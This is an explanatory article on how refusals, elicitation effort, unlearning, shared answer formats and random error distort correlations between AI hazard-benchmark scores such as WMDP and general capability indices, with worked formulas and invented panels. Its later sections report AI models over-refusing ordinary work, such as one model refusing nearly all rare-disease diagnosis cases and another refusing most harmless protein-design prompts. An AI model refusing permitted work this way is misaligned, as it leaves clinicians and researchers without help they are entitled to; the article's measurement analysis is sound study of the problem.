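# Measurement confounds in correlating hazard evaluations with general AI capability

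## Hazard scores, general capability indices and how they are correlated

AI developers, government institutes and academic researchers test large language models for abilities that could help someone cause serious harm, such as knowledge of how to make a biological or chemical weapon, or skill at breaking into computer systems. A model's result on such a test is its hazard score. Researchers also test the same models on mathematics, science, coding and everyday reasoning, and often combine those results into one number per model, called a general capability index. Across a few dozen models, hazard scores tend to rise with the index. The correlation measures how closely the two rise together, and people read it as a sign of how strongly dangerous ability is linked to general ability.

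That reading is sound only if the scores reflect ability and little else. But the scores also depend on whether the model refused to answer, how hard the testers worked to get its best performance, which version they tested, and what software surrounded the model. Any such factor that changes the correlation is a confound.

### What one point on the plot stands for

A standard public hazard test is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark, introduced by Li, Pan and colleagues in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024). It has 3,668 multiple-choice questions: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cyber attack and 408 on chemistry. Each has four options, so random guessing scores about 25%. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions from threat models, which describe the steps an attacker would have to take, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each question.

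The questions are a proxy for dangerous knowledge because a public list of questions about real weapon recipes would itself help attackers. They cover material that is a precursor, a neighbour or a component of that knowledge. For example, they cover laboratory methods for reconstructing viruses from genetic material, but not a recipe for smallpox. Li and colleagues conclude that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge an attacker would want, but that a high score does not show that a model is dangerous, because it may still be unable to put the facts together into a working sequence of steps.

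A general capability index can be a simple average. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) puts two tests of academic knowledge, MMLU and GPQA, on a common scale and takes the mean. More elaborate indices, such as the widely used Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from the research organisation Epoch AI, combine dozens of benchmarks. *Frontier Lag* (2026) points out that any single number hides how a model's capabilities differ across areas, and Epoch warns that a narrow model may receive a low ECI score while being very capable in its own field. This matters for hazard research because a model specialised in biology or hacking could combine a modest index with a high hazard score.

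Each point on the scatter plot represents one version of one model, tested under one set-up. Its horizontal position is the index and its vertical position is the hazard score. A point is often based on a single run. Wang and colleagues, for example, ran each model once per benchmark. The set of models on the plot is the panel, and the correlation is a property of the panel, not of any individual model.

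### Why people compute the correlation

One reason to correlate hazard scores with a general capability index is forecasting. Nobody can test future models yet, but general capability has risen steadily enough to extrapolate. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which builds a capability score to compare prices of AI services, reports a correlation of 0.880 between that score and release date across 757 models. If hazard scores follow the index closely, a forecast of the index also predicts the hazard scores. Training compute, the amount of calculation used to make a model, might give even earlier warning, because a developer knows before training begins roughly how much it will use. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, similarly interpret their WMDP results to mean that more capable models are more likely to have knowledge that someone could misuse.

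The forecasting argument is weaker because two quantities that both rise with time will correlate even if they have little to do with each other. *The Price of Intelligence* reports that its capability score also correlates at 0.930 with ECI over 504 models, but a high correlation is the minimum to expect here, since the paper acknowledges that almost any competent capability measure would pass such checks.

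The other motive is to find out whether a model could be strong at research yet weak at dangerous tasks. Li and colleagues designed WMDP partly so that developers could lower a model's accuracy on it while preserving the model's general scores. A very high correlation seems to make this less feasible, but isn't enough to rule it out.

The correlation describes the models that developers happened to build, and few of those developers had tried to separate hazardous capability from general capability. A single model with a hazard score far below the trend would show that this is possible, even if the correlation among the other models were almost perfect.

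### Correlation, regression line and residual

The table shows the arithmetic for four models that Li and colleagues tested. MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, stands in for the general capability index, and the hazard score is accuracy on the biology part of WMDP. The last two columns come from a straight line fitted to the four models' pairs of scores.

| Model | MMLU (%) | WMDP biology (%) | Predicted by the line | Residual |
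|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 58.1 | 63.7 | 65.1 | −1.4 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 68.2 | 74.8 | 72.3 | +2.5 |
| Yi-34B | 72.6 | 75.3 | 75.4 | −0.1 |
| GPT-4 | 83.4 | 82.2 | 83.1 | −0.9 |

Pearson correlation, written *r*, measures how closely the points keep to a straight line. Call a model's index *g* and its hazard score *h*. For each model, take the distance of *g* from the panel's average and the distance of *h* from its average, and multiply the two. The product is positive when a model is above average on both or below average on both. Add up the products, then divide by a quantity that removes the units:

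$$r = \frac{\sum_i (g_i-\bar g)(h_i-\bar h)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (g_i-\bar g)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (h_i-\bar h)^2}}$$

The correlation *r* always lies between −1 and +1. A value of +1 means all points lie on a rising line, −1 means they all lie on a falling line, and 0 means there is no straight-line trend. For the four models, the numerator is 234.4 and the denominator is 240.7, so *r* is about 0.97.

Spearman rank correlation, written ρ, applies the same formula to the models' ranks instead of their scores. It therefore detects any relation that keeps rising, curved or straight, and a single extreme score cannot dominate it. The four models rank in the same order on MMLU and on WMDP biology, so ρ is exactly 1. On the cyber questions, Mixtral-8x7B scored 52.0% and Yi-34B 49.7%, which reverses their MMLU order and lowers ρ to 0.8. Because ranks don't reflect the size of a gap, a 2.3-point difference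 can change ρ this much in such a small panel.

The regression line is the straight line that minimizes the sum of the squared vertical distances to the points. Its slope here is about 0.71, so each extra point on MMLU goes with roughly 0.7 of a point more on WMDP biology. A high correlation does not imply a steep slope, because the points can lie close to a nearly flat line, where the hazard score barely changes as MMLU rises.

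A residual is the gap between a model's actual hazard score and the score the line predicts for it:

$$e_i = h_i - (\beta_0 + \beta_1 g_i)$$

where β₁ is the slope and β₀ the height at which the line starts. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) uses the same formula on two ordinary benchmarks, one for coding and one for science, to show where each developer's models depart from the common trend. In hazard research a negative residual marks a model with less dangerous ability, as measured, than its general level would suggest. The residuals in the table are all small. By contrast, a version of Yi-34B from which Li and colleagues had deliberately removed hazardous knowledge would lie about 43 points below the line.

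Residuals can also be used to compare two safety tests after removing the effect of general capability. Wang and colleagues convert all scores to ranks, predict each test's ranks from the capability ranks, and correlate the residuals. This adjustment removes only what the chosen index measures, as they acknowledge, and theirs measures academic knowledge but not planning or tool use.

### The *Safetywashing* method

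Ren and colleagues use the word "safetywashing" for presenting capability gains as safety gains. To detect it, they checked whether dozens of safety benchmarks, including WMDP, correlate with general capability.

The method starts with a table of scores, with one row per model and one column for each of twelve ordinary benchmarks. The benchmarks include MMLU, MedQA (medical exam questions), GSM8K (school mathematics) and several tests of common sense. The main analysis covers 26 chat models, which have been further trained to follow instructions and hold a conversation. A separate analysis covers 27 base models, which lack that training.

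Because the benchmarks differ in difficulty and spread, each column was then standardised to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Principal component analysis was used to find the weighted sum of the columns along which the models differ most. This sum is the first principal component, and a model's value on it is its "capabilities score". Among the chat models, the scores range from −7.56 for Qwen-1.5 0.5B to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B. A score is meaningful only relative to those of other models in the same panel.

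A single component captures 70.8% of the variance in the twelve benchmarks for chat models and 78.3% for base models. If the benchmarks were uncorrelated, it would capture about 8% in a very large panel of models. One number therefore summarises these benchmarks fairly well, although it leaves out about 29% of the variance among chat models.

Ren and colleagues computed the Spearman correlation between the capabilities score and each safety benchmark. They then repeated this with training compute in place of the capabilities score. Where no compute figure had been published, they estimated it as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens (the word fragments a model learns from). They had compute estimates for 21 of the 26 chat models.

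### The WMDP results of 2024

Ren and colleagues print correlations as percentages, so −87.5% means −0.875 on the usual scale.

| WMDP part | Capability, chat models | Compute, chat models | Capability, base models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | −87.5% | −91.1% | −92.5% |
| Chemistry | −81.1% | −83.0% | −90.8% |
| Cyber | −86.0% | −85.7% | −88.4% |

The minus signs come from the method's convention that a higher score on any test means a safer model. On WMDP, a model that answers more questions correctly therefore gets a lower safety score. Without this reversal, the biology correlation would be +87.5%. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026), which correlates the forecasting errors of 31 models with ECI, flips its signs so that a positive number means that more capable models do better. Anyone who compares correlations across papers has to check each paper's sign convention first.

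The 87.5% correlation between WMDP biology and the capabilities score is high by the yardsticks Ren and colleagues offer. Scores on the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams meant to measure much the same thing, correlate at 81.5%. Pairs of capability benchmarks for chat models correlate at 67.5% on average, and Ren and colleagues treat anything below 40% as low. Their appendix shows that WMDP biology correlates with the capabilities score more strongly than eight of the twelve benchmarks that make up that score, including MMLU at 83.2%, so by this measure the hazard test behaved like another general knowledge test.

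The compute column adds less than it seems to, because it measures nearly the same thing as the capabilities score. Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 96.5% between the two for base models. They also conclude that the potential for weaponisation "increases significantly" with capability, but a multiple-choice test can't support that conclusion, given what the WMDP paper says about high scores. The results are good evidence that hazardous knowledge grew along with general knowledge among the open models of early 2024, but they don't show whether practical skill did too.

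### What has changed since

The 2024 panel was unusually uniform in that all 26 chat models were open-weight, meaning that their developers had published the files for anyone to run. Ren and colleagues mostly left closed models out because it was hard to obtain the probabilities that these models assign to each answer. The usual WMDP procedure needs those probabilities because it counts as the answer whichever of the letters A to D the model assigns the highest probability. This produces an answer even when the model would refuse the question in conversation, so a refusal cannot lower its score.

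The same paper contains some evidence that refusals may distort the correlation on benchmarks where they can affect the score. HarmBench is a set of 410 requests for illegal or harmful behaviour, and the score is the share of requests that fail to produce it. For plain requests, the correlation with capability was −65.5% among base models and −18.2% among chat models. For WMDP as a whole, it was nearly the same in both groups, at −90.6% among base models and −88.6% among chat models. One would expect this pattern if developers had taught their models to refuse to different degrees. The evidence is only suggestive, because chat training changes more than refusals and the two panels are not identical.

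Since then, models have come to differ far more in how readily they refuse, in which versions of each exist, and in the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools, memory and instructions. Wang and colleagues, for example, accessed up to 22 models from nine developers through the developers' or resellers' online interfaces. Only 19 could take AgentHarm, which tests whether a model carries out harmful multi-step tasks, because the test requires built-in support for tools. A model's AgentHarm safety score is high when it completes little of the harmful work. Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.89 and o3-mini 0.77, although their accuracies on GPQA, a hard science test, were 30.4% and 77.2%. The weaker model may have been unable to do the tasks and the stronger one may have refused, but the score does not distinguish inability from refusal.

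*FUSE* (2026) gives separate scores for hazardous knowledge and defence against harmful requests. Across twelve models, the two rankings correlate at 0.557, with a 95% interval from 0.022 to 0.875. This estimate is too imprecise to establish how strongly the two are related, but it doesn't justify treating them as one quantity.

Several factors can distort the correlation between hazard scores and a general capability index. Some testers count a refusal as a wrong answer, so a model that knows the answer but won't give it is scored as if it didn't know. Some test the deployed version of a model, while others test a helpful-only version trained not to refuse. Developers may have removed hazardous knowledge from a finished model (unlearning) or kept it out of the training data (data filtering), which lowers the hazard score but barely changes the index. Testers also put different amounts of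 effort into elicitation, the work of drawing out a model's best performance, and a better scaffold can raise a model's score without any change to the model. When a benchmark is saturated, the best models all score just below its ceiling, which makes them hard to distinguish. A test of recalled facts may correlate with the index quite differently from a test of practical tasks. The choice of index also affects the correlation, and a small panel made up of models from the same few families provides less independent evidence than its size suggests.

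## How a measurement error changes a correlation

A hazard score mixes what a model can do with errors in measuring it. For model *i*, the mixture is:

$$h_i = t_i + b_i + \varepsilon_i$$

Here *h* is the observed hazard score and *t* is the true score, the accuracy the model would reach if only its knowledge and skill counted. Systematic error, *b*, stays about the same each time the test is run in the same way. For example, a model trained to refuse virology questions will refuse them again when retested. Random error, ε, changes from run to run and averages out to zero. The general capability index also contains both kinds of error.

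A confound is a source of systematic error that differs between models and so changes the correlation. Averaging over repeated runs reduces random error but does not remove a confound. Saccenti, Hendriks and Smilde (2020), in *Corruption of the Pearson correlation coefficient by measurement error*, make the same distinction for laboratory instruments. They explain that systematic error is reproducible, so a scientist who knows its source can correct for it, while random error can only be described statistically.

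### Telling a confound from a real difference

A real difference between models is a difference in *t*. If a developer leaves virology papers out of the training data, the model's low virology score reflects a real gap in its knowledge. Its point may fall far below the regression line and lower the correlation, but the measurement is sound. If the model could answer the questions but refuses to, the low score is an error for a researcher measuring the model's knowledge, and the refusal is a confound. The same score is correct for a researcher measuring what a member of the public can get out of the deployed version, because refusals limit what the public can get.

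Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, propose deciding before the analysis which test settings belong to the question and which are incidental. In their example, two small language models answer ARC-Easy, a set of 2,365 multiple-choice questions. Llama-3.2-3B leads Qwen2-1.5B by 3.8 percentage points when the prompt has no worked examples, but trails by 16.6 points when it has two. When Li and Ni supplied the same two examples as earlier turns of a conversation, Llama's score no longer dropped. This suggests that the prompt's layout caused the drop, since Llama's knowledge was the same throughout. Among 270 comparisons of models on four benchmarks, they found 16 such reversals, and averaging the two settings hid 15 of them by showing a single winner.

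### Eight invented models

An invented panel of eight models can show the effect of systematic errors because the true scores are known. The models have index values from 1 to 8, and their true hazard accuracies rise almost linearly from 30% to 76%.

Suppose the strongest model refuses 60% of the questions and the tester counts each refusal as a wrong answer. If the model is equally likely to refuse questions it could and could not answer, it keeps 40% of its correct answers, and its score drops from 76 to 30.4. The table also shows the result when the strongest model refuses 60% and the second strongest also refuses 40%. In the last column, the weakest model refuses nothing and each stronger model refuses five percentage points more than the one before, up to 35%.

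| Index | True accuracy (%) | Strongest refuses 60% | Second strongest also refuses 40% | Refusals rise steadily |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30.0 |
| 2 | 36 | 36 | 36 | 34.2 |
| 3 | 45 | 45 | 45 | 40.5 |
| 4 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 42.5 |
| 5 | 58 | 58 | 58 | 46.4 |
| 6 | 63 | 63 | 63 | 47.3 |
| 7 | 72 | 72 | 43.2 | 50.4 |
| 8 | 76 | 30.4 | 30.4 | 49.4 |
| **Spearman** | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.98 |
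| **Pearson** | 0.998 | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.96 |
| **Slope (points per index unit)** | 6.7 | 2.9 | 1.2 | 2.9 |

One refusing model out of eight can halve the Spearman correlation. Using ranks does not prevent this, because when the strongest model refuses, it can fall from rank 8 to rank 2, which moves six others up one place each.

The refusals also distort the residuals of models that refused nothing. On the true scores, the model with index 7 lies 1.5 points above the regression line. When the strongest model refuses, the line flattens, and the model with index 7, still scoring 72, lies 16.7 points above it. Someone looking for models with unusual hazardous ability would wrongly pick it out.

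A tester cannot tell from the scores alone that refusals are the cause. If the strongest model had known only 30.4% of the answers, the plot, both correlations and the slope would be the same. To tell the two cases apart, the tester needs other information, such as a count of the refusals or the score of a helpful-only version of the model.

### Where the error falls

How an error changes the correlation depends on which models it affects. Suppose a badly worded prompt lowers every model's score by 10 points. Because all the scores shift equally, both correlations, the slope and the residuals stay the same. Such an error matters only to someone who compares a score with a fixed danger threshold.

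An equal refusal rate lowers strong models' scores by more points than weak models' scores. If every model in the panel refuses 20% of the questions, the weakest loses 6 points and the strongest loses 15.2. The correlations do not change, because every score shrinks by the same factor, but the slope falls from 6.7 to 5.4.

When systematic error rises or falls with capability, the slope changes by a simple amount:

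$$\beta_{\text{observed}} = \beta_{\text{true}} + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(g,b)}{\mathrm{Var}(g)}$$

The last term is the slope of a line fitted through the errors. It is −3.8 both in the panel with one refusing model and in the panel with steadily rising refusals, so the slope falls from 6.7 to 2.9 in each. The correlations differ, at 0.46 and 0.96 respectively, because a correlation also depends on how widely the points scatter around the line. A single large error puts one point far from the rest, while errors that grow smoothly change the slope but leave the points in a nearly straight line. A researcher who reports only the correlation would see almost no sign of the steadily rising refusals, even though they make the strongest model's score 26.6 points too low.

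An error confined to one developer's models combines these effects. If one company made the two strongest models, their refusals would produce the results in the fourth column of the table, where hardly any correlation remains. If it made the two weakest models instead, and they had refusal rates of 60% and 40%, their scores would fall to 12 and 21.6. The Spearman correlation would stay at 1.00, the Pearson correlation would fall only to 0.97, and the slope would rise to 9.1. The same company policy can therefore nearly erase the trend or make it look steeper, depending on where the company's models rank in the panel. Real panels are more likely to show a weakened correlation if the developers of the strongest models also train them hardest to refuse.

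### Random error and attenuation

Random error pulls a correlation towards zero, on average. Statisticians call this attenuation, and Spearman (1904), in *The Proof and Measurement of Association between two things*, gave it its classic treatment. The size of the effect depends on reliability, the share of the variance in a set of scores that comes from true differences between the models:

$$R = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(t)}{\mathrm{Var}(t)+\mathrm{Var}(\varepsilon)}$$

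$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_g R_h}$$

If the true correlation is 0.90 and the reliabilities are 0.8 for the hazard test and 0.9 for the index, the expected measured correlation is 0.90 × √(0.8 × 0.9), or about 0.76. This formula applies to Pearson correlations and is only a rough guide for rank correlations.

Adding more models does not remove the gap; it only gives a more precise estimate of the lowered correlation. The textbook *An Introduction to the theory of statistics* proves that errors of observation lower the correlation and notes that more observations do not correct this. Repeating the runs does help, because averaging *K* runs divides the variance of the random error by *K*. With a single-run reliability of 0.8, the average of two runs has a reliability of 0.89 and the average of four has 0.94. In the example above, four runs of the hazard test would raise the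 expected correlation from 0.76 to 0.83. The rest of the gap comes from the error in the index and the random error that remains in the hazard test.

Reliability also depends on how widely the panel's true scores vary. If each answer to the 408 chemistry questions of WMDP is an independent draw, a model with a true accuracy of 75% has a random error of about 2 points. With that same error, reliability is about 0.98 in a panel whose true scores have a standard deviation of 16 points, but only about 0.66 among top models with a standard deviation of 3 points.

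Random error affects the slope differently from the correlation. Noise in the hazard score scatters the points but does not change the slope on average, whereas noise in the index multiplies the slope by the index's reliability. With a reliability of 0.9, a true slope of 6.7 would be estimated at about 6.0.

These effects hold on average, but the correlation in a small panel can be far from the average. Saccenti and colleagues measured five samples of fish extract ten times each and correlated two of the signals. When they used one randomly chosen measurement per sample, the correlation fell anywhere between −1 and +1. Averaging the repeats narrowed the range considerably, but it stayed wide because there were only five samples.

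### Dividing the error back out

The attenuation formula suggests correcting the observed correlation by dividing it by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. Li and Ni list three requirements for this correction: the noise must average to zero for every unit (here, every model), the errors in the two measures must be independent, and no repetition of the test may shift all units' scores at once.

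Even when those conditions hold, the correction can fail badly, because researchers have to estimate the reliabilities, and dividing by a number near zero gives meaningless results. Li and Ni applied it to two measures of how hard training images are to learn, in each of the 100 classes of the CIFAR-100 image collection. Each class had about 500 images, and they averaged the scores over two training runs. In 70 classes the "corrected" correlation exceeded 1 in absolute value, which is impossible, and the largest was about 24,000.

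Li and Ni propose correcting the correlation only if both reliabilities are significantly above zero, and then dividing by cautious upper estimates of them. In a simulation with 500 units, this reduced the mean squared error from 0.105 to 0.048. But they say the method helps once the reliabilities are well estimated, and hazard panels usually contain a few dozen models at most. For panels this small, repeating the test before computing the correlation is probably a better use of effort than correcting the result.

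Neither approach removes a confound. The strongest hypothetical model would refuse about 60% of the questions on every run, so repeated runs would agree closely and the estimated reliability would be close to 1. Dividing by that estimate would leave the correlation at 0.46, and the high reliability would make the correlation look more trustworthy than it is.

### Errors that raise a correlation

An error that affects both the hazard score and the capability index can make them correlate more strongly than the underlying abilities do. In a laboratory, a mistake in preparing a sample affects every substance measured in it. Similarly, a language model that handles multiple-choice instructions badly loses marks on both a biology hazard test and a general knowledge test, whatever it knows about either subject.

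Saccenti and colleagues derive the size of the effect. In the simplest case both measures have the same error variances. Let *s* be the variance of the shared error and *u* the variance of the separate errors, each divided by the variance of the true scores:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = \frac{r_{\text{true}}+s}{1+s+u}$$

With *s* at 0.5 and no separate error, a true correlation of 0.30 becomes 0.53, and a true correlation of −0.30 becomes +0.13. When both kinds of error are present, the true correlation determines whether the observed one is higher or lower. If *s* and *u* are both 0.2, a true 0.30 rises to 0.36, a true 0.50 stays the same, and a true 0.90 falls to 0.79. Shared error therefore distorts the correlation most when the abilities are only weakly related.

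Under the same formula, shared error would have to be large to fully explain the 2024 WMDP results. Raising a true correlation of 0.50 to the 0.875 that Ren and colleagues found for biology would require shared error with three times the variance of the true differences, even with no other noise. The comparison is loose because their figure is a rank correlation, but it suggests that shared format is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

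A shared answer format could still account for part of the correlation between two benchmarks. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, compared the rankings of 53 models across dozens of capability and safety benchmarks. Among the reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, a shared answer format was a better predictor of how closely two benchmarks correlated (coefficient 0.275) than a shared subject was (0.138).

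Including the hazard test in the capability index also inflates the correlation, because the hazard score then correlates partly with itself. If an index averages twelve uncorrelated, equally variable benchmarks and one of them is the hazard test, the hazard score will correlate with the index at 1/√12, or about 0.29. With only two benchmarks, the figure is 0.71. Ren and colleagues kept WMDP out of their capabilities score, so their hazard correlations don't have this problem. Although it does inflate the correlations for the twelve benchmarks that make up the score, WMDP biology still correlated with the score more strongly than eight of them did.

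Systematic error in the hazard score alone can also raise a correlation if the error rises with the index. Testers might put more work into drawing out the abilities of the best-known models. If true hazardous ability had no relation to the index, the extra effort added points in proportion to the index, and those points varied as much between models as the true scores did, the correlation would be 0.71.

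### Reading a high or a low correlation

A high correlation does not show that the scores were measured well. The simplest proof is the panel with steadily rising refusals, where the Pearson correlation is 0.96 even though seven of the eight scores are wrong.

A scoring formula can produce a high correlation by itself. Ren and colleagues used two measures of calibration, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right, on the same chat models. The Brier score, which averages the squared gaps between predicted probabilities and outcomes, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy. A direct measure of calibration error had a correlation of only 20.1%. The Brier score also includes a component that shrinks as accuracy rises, so differences in the score between models mostly reflect differences in accuracy. Wang and colleagues found a similar split on R-Judge, which asks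 a model to decide whether records of an AI agent's actions are unsafe. Across 20 models, balanced accuracy, which weighs safe and unsafe records equally, had a correlation of 0.71 with MMLU. The share of safe records that a model labeled safe had a correlation of only 0.16 with MMLU.

A test may also measure something other than what its label says. Developers use BBQ, a set of questions about ambiguous social situations, to test models for bias. The right answer is that the passage doesn't settle the question, and a model can miss it because of prejudice or poor reasoning. Desai and colleagues found that model rankings by accuracy on BBQ correlate more strongly with rankings on reasoning tests than with rankings on other bias tests.

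Even two accurate tests can correlate mainly because of a third factor, such as model size. *BenchScope* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.96 between BBH and MMLU-Pro, two demanding general benchmarks. It also reports that some pairs of benchmarks correlate negatively among models of the same size. In a panel that runs from very small to very large models, size could raise both the hazard score and the capability index, hiding a similar negative correlation between them.

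A low correlation is just as ambiguous. In the invented panel, refusals lowered the correlation from 1.00 to 0.26, even though the true scores still correlated almost perfectly with the index. Random error also lowers the correlation, and it does so more in a narrow panel. Desai and colleagues found that safety benchmarks with the same label often correlate weakly with one another, but they do not conclude that the benchmarks are poorly constructed, because a label such as "bias" may cover several different things.

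Correlations are also harder to detect when few models are tested. After adjusting for academic knowledge, Wang and colleagues found no significant link between three agent-safety scores and success on ordinary multi-step retail tasks. But with about 20 models, their test could detect a correlation 80% of the time only if it was roughly 0.62 or stronger. For AgentHarm, the interval ran from −0.79 to +0.23, which is consistent with a strong negative correlation or none, so they do not claim to have shown that the two abilities are separate.

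## Refusals counted as wrong answers

Counting a refusal as a wrong answer lowers a model's hazard score without changing what the model knows. By 2026, some of the strongest models refused ordinary medical questions as well as dangerous ones so often that the scoring rule could determine which model looked most capable.

### How refusal training lowers a score

Refusal training comes after a model has learned most of what it knows. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company trained its open-weight model, Beam, to refuse. Reflection gathered harmful requests, attempts to trick a model into helping, and harmless requests that look harmful. A model with the company's safety policy in its prompt wrote several answers to each request, and a judge model discarded those that helped with harmful requests or refused harmless ones. Reflection trained a copy of Beam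 on the remaining answers. It then rewarded the copy for refusing or redirecting harmful requests and for answering harmless ones, with five harmful tasks for every harmless one.

During this reward stage, the rate of correct refusals rose by 8.3% in relative terms, but the rate of answers to harmless requests fell by 10.5%. A later stage merged the copy with another trained for coding and reasoning, which restored most of the lost answers but removed some correct refusals. Training a model to refuse dangerous questions can therefore make it refuse some harmless ones.

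A refusal doesn't remove a model's knowledge, whether it comes from the model's training or from an external filter. In *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026) asked a model that Anthropic had released that June to diagnose 1,122 rare-disease cases, and it refused 1,115. When they retried the refused cases with a plainer prompt that no longer cast the model as a decision support system for a specialist, it answered 104 and put the right disease first in 39.4% of those. The model presumably had the same knowledge under both prompts.

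Safety training may also reduce accuracy on the questions a model does answer. Okonkwo and colleagues cite an earlier study in which safety training lowered GPT-4's raw accuracy by three to five points. If part of that drop came from questions the model answered, correcting for refusals cannot recover that part.

If the most capable models refuse most often, counting refusals as wrong answers distorts the trend most at the high-capability end, and some evidence suggests that they do. SecureBio, an organisation that tests AI models for biological risk, built a prompt set called BioTIER to check whether models refuse dangerous biology requests and answer harmless ones. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that the least cautious model refused under 10% of the dangerous prompts and the most cautious refused almost 100%. A few highly capable closed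 models had the strongest safeguards, while many of the models that seldom refused were older or smaller.

But there are large exceptions, because refusal depends on a developer's policy as well as on a model's capability. For *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) wrote 47 protein-design tasks, each in three versions that differ only in the target: a harmless human protein, a protein from a dangerous pathogen, or one from a more tightly controlled pathogen or a toxin. They ran all 141 prompts five times on each of 19 models. Refusal rates ranged from 0.1% for Llama 3.3 70B to 94.6% for Kimi K2.6. Among well-known closed models, Claude Opus 4.7 refused 90.9% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 7.8%.

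After adjusting for task type and risk level, Weidener and colleagues estimate that the odds of a refusal were 21 times as high for Anthropic's models as for the others (95% interval 5.7 to 77.6, allowing for repeated answers from the same model). With differences this large between developers, refusals would scatter the points on a plot of hazard scores against general capability, as well as bend the trend.

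Refusal rates can also change abruptly within one family of models. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 behaved almost identically, each refusing 75.0% of the prompts overall. But Opus 4.7 refused 76.6% of the harmless human-protein versions, up from 33.3% for Opus 4.6. On a hazard test that counted refusals as wrong answers, such a change could look like a sudden loss of biological knowledge.

### Raw accuracy, corrected accuracy and bounds

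Suppose a test has *N* questions, of which a model refuses *R* and answers *C* correctly. Raw accuracy divides the correct answers by all the questions. Refusal-corrected accuracy divides them by the questions the model did not refuse:

$$A_{\text{raw}}=\frac{C}{N} \qquad\qquad A_{\text{corrected}}=\frac{C}{N-R}$$

Neither formula uses information about how the model would have done on the refused questions. Raw accuracy is calculated as if the model would have failed all of them, and corrected accuracy as if it would have done exactly as well on them as on the rest.

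A tester who wants to avoid both assumptions can calculate bounds, first by counting every refused question as wrong and then by counting every one as right. The accuracy *A* that the model would have reached by answering everything lies between the two:

$$\frac{C}{N}\;\le\;A\;\le\;\frac{C+R}{N}$$

The interval is as wide as the refusal rate, so a model that refuses 20% of a test has a 20-point interval, however many questions the test contains. The bounds cover only the uncertainty due to refusals. Random error in the answered questions adds further uncertainty.

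To see when the correction works, call the refusal rate *f* and the unknown accuracy on the refused questions *q*:

$$A=(1-f)\,A_{\text{corrected}}+f\,q$$

$$A_{\text{corrected}}-A=f\,(A_{\text{corrected}}-q)$$

Leaving refused questions out of the accuracy calculation corrects the score exactly if the model would have done equally well on refused and answered questions. It overstates accuracy if the refused questions were harder for the model and understates it if they were easier. The error grows with the refusal rate. If the model would have scored 20 points lower on the refused questions than on the answered ones, corrected accuracy is 1 point too high at a 5% refusal rate and 10 points too high at 50%.

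### Claude Fable 5 on biomedical tests

Okonkwo and colleagues compared Claude Fable 5 with two older Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8, and OpenAI's GPT-5 on eight biomedical benchmarks. They asked each question once and scored every answer against a fixed key. They counted a response as a refusal if the developer's interface reported one or the text matched a fixed list of refusal phrases. Fable 5 refused at least 8% of the questions on six benchmarks, while the other three models refused at most 0.4% on the text benchmarks.

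The table covers those six. The upper bounds, the raw scores for the two image tests, and the corrected score for RareBench can be calculated from the published counts and percentages.

| Benchmark | Refused by Fable 5 (%) | Raw accuracy, lower bound (%) | Corrected accuracy (%) | Upper bound (%) | Best of the other three models (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 17.4 | 79.7 | 96.6 | 97.2 | 96.0 |
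| PubMedQA | 20.0 | 65.0 | 81.3 | 85.0 | 76.6 |
| MedXpertQA, text | 12.4 | 57.7 | 66.1 | 70.1 | 54.6 |
| MedXpertQA, images | 8.0 | 73.8 | 80.2 | 81.8 | 67.2 |
| PathVQA | 41.5 | 17.0 | 29.3 | 58.5 | 21.6 |
| RareBench, first diagnosis | 99.4 | 0.4 | 67 | 99.7 | 27.7 |

MedQA contains 1,273 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Fable 5 refused 222, answered 1,015 correctly and got 36 wrong. Its raw accuracy is 1,015/1,273, or 79.7%, and its corrected accuracy is 1,015/1,051, or 96.6%. Counting the refused questions as right gives 1,237/1,273, or about 97.2%. Fable 5 comes last of the four models on raw accuracy and first on corrected accuracy.

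The other models' answers help narrow the interval. Of the 258 questions that Fable 5 either refused or got wrong, all three other models answered 215 correctly. Only 36 of the 258 were wrong answers, so at least 179 of those 215 were refusals. If Fable 5 could also have answered those 179 correctly, its accuracy on the full test would have been at least 93.8%. Refusals, rather than a loss of medical knowledge, therefore very likely explain most of its low raw score.

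Okonkwo and colleagues conclude that Fable 5 matches or exceeds every other model on every benchmark once they exclude refusals. The MedQA scores don't settle this, because Fable 5's 96.6% covers only the 1,051 questions it answered, while GPT-5's 96.0% covers all 1,273. GPT-5 made about 51 errors. If they all fell among the questions Fable 5 answered, GPT-5 scored 95.1% on those questions, below Fable 5. If as many as 43 fell among the questions Fable 5 refused, the most the counts allow, GPT-5 scored 99.2% on the answered ones, above Fable 5. A fair comparison would score both models on the same questions.

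On PubMedQA, which asks about the abstracts of research papers, Fable 5 refused 200 of 1,000 questions. It would have needed to get 116 of them (58%) right to match the best of the other models. That seems likely for a model that got 81.3% of the rest right, but the bounds don't rule out that it would have fallen short. The other models' answers don't provide a useful floor, since all three were right on only 34.6% of the questions that Fable 5 missed or refused.

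On both parts of MedXpertQA, a test at the level of specialist exams, Fable 5 outscores the others even when every refusal is counted as wrong, so the comparison needs no such assumption.

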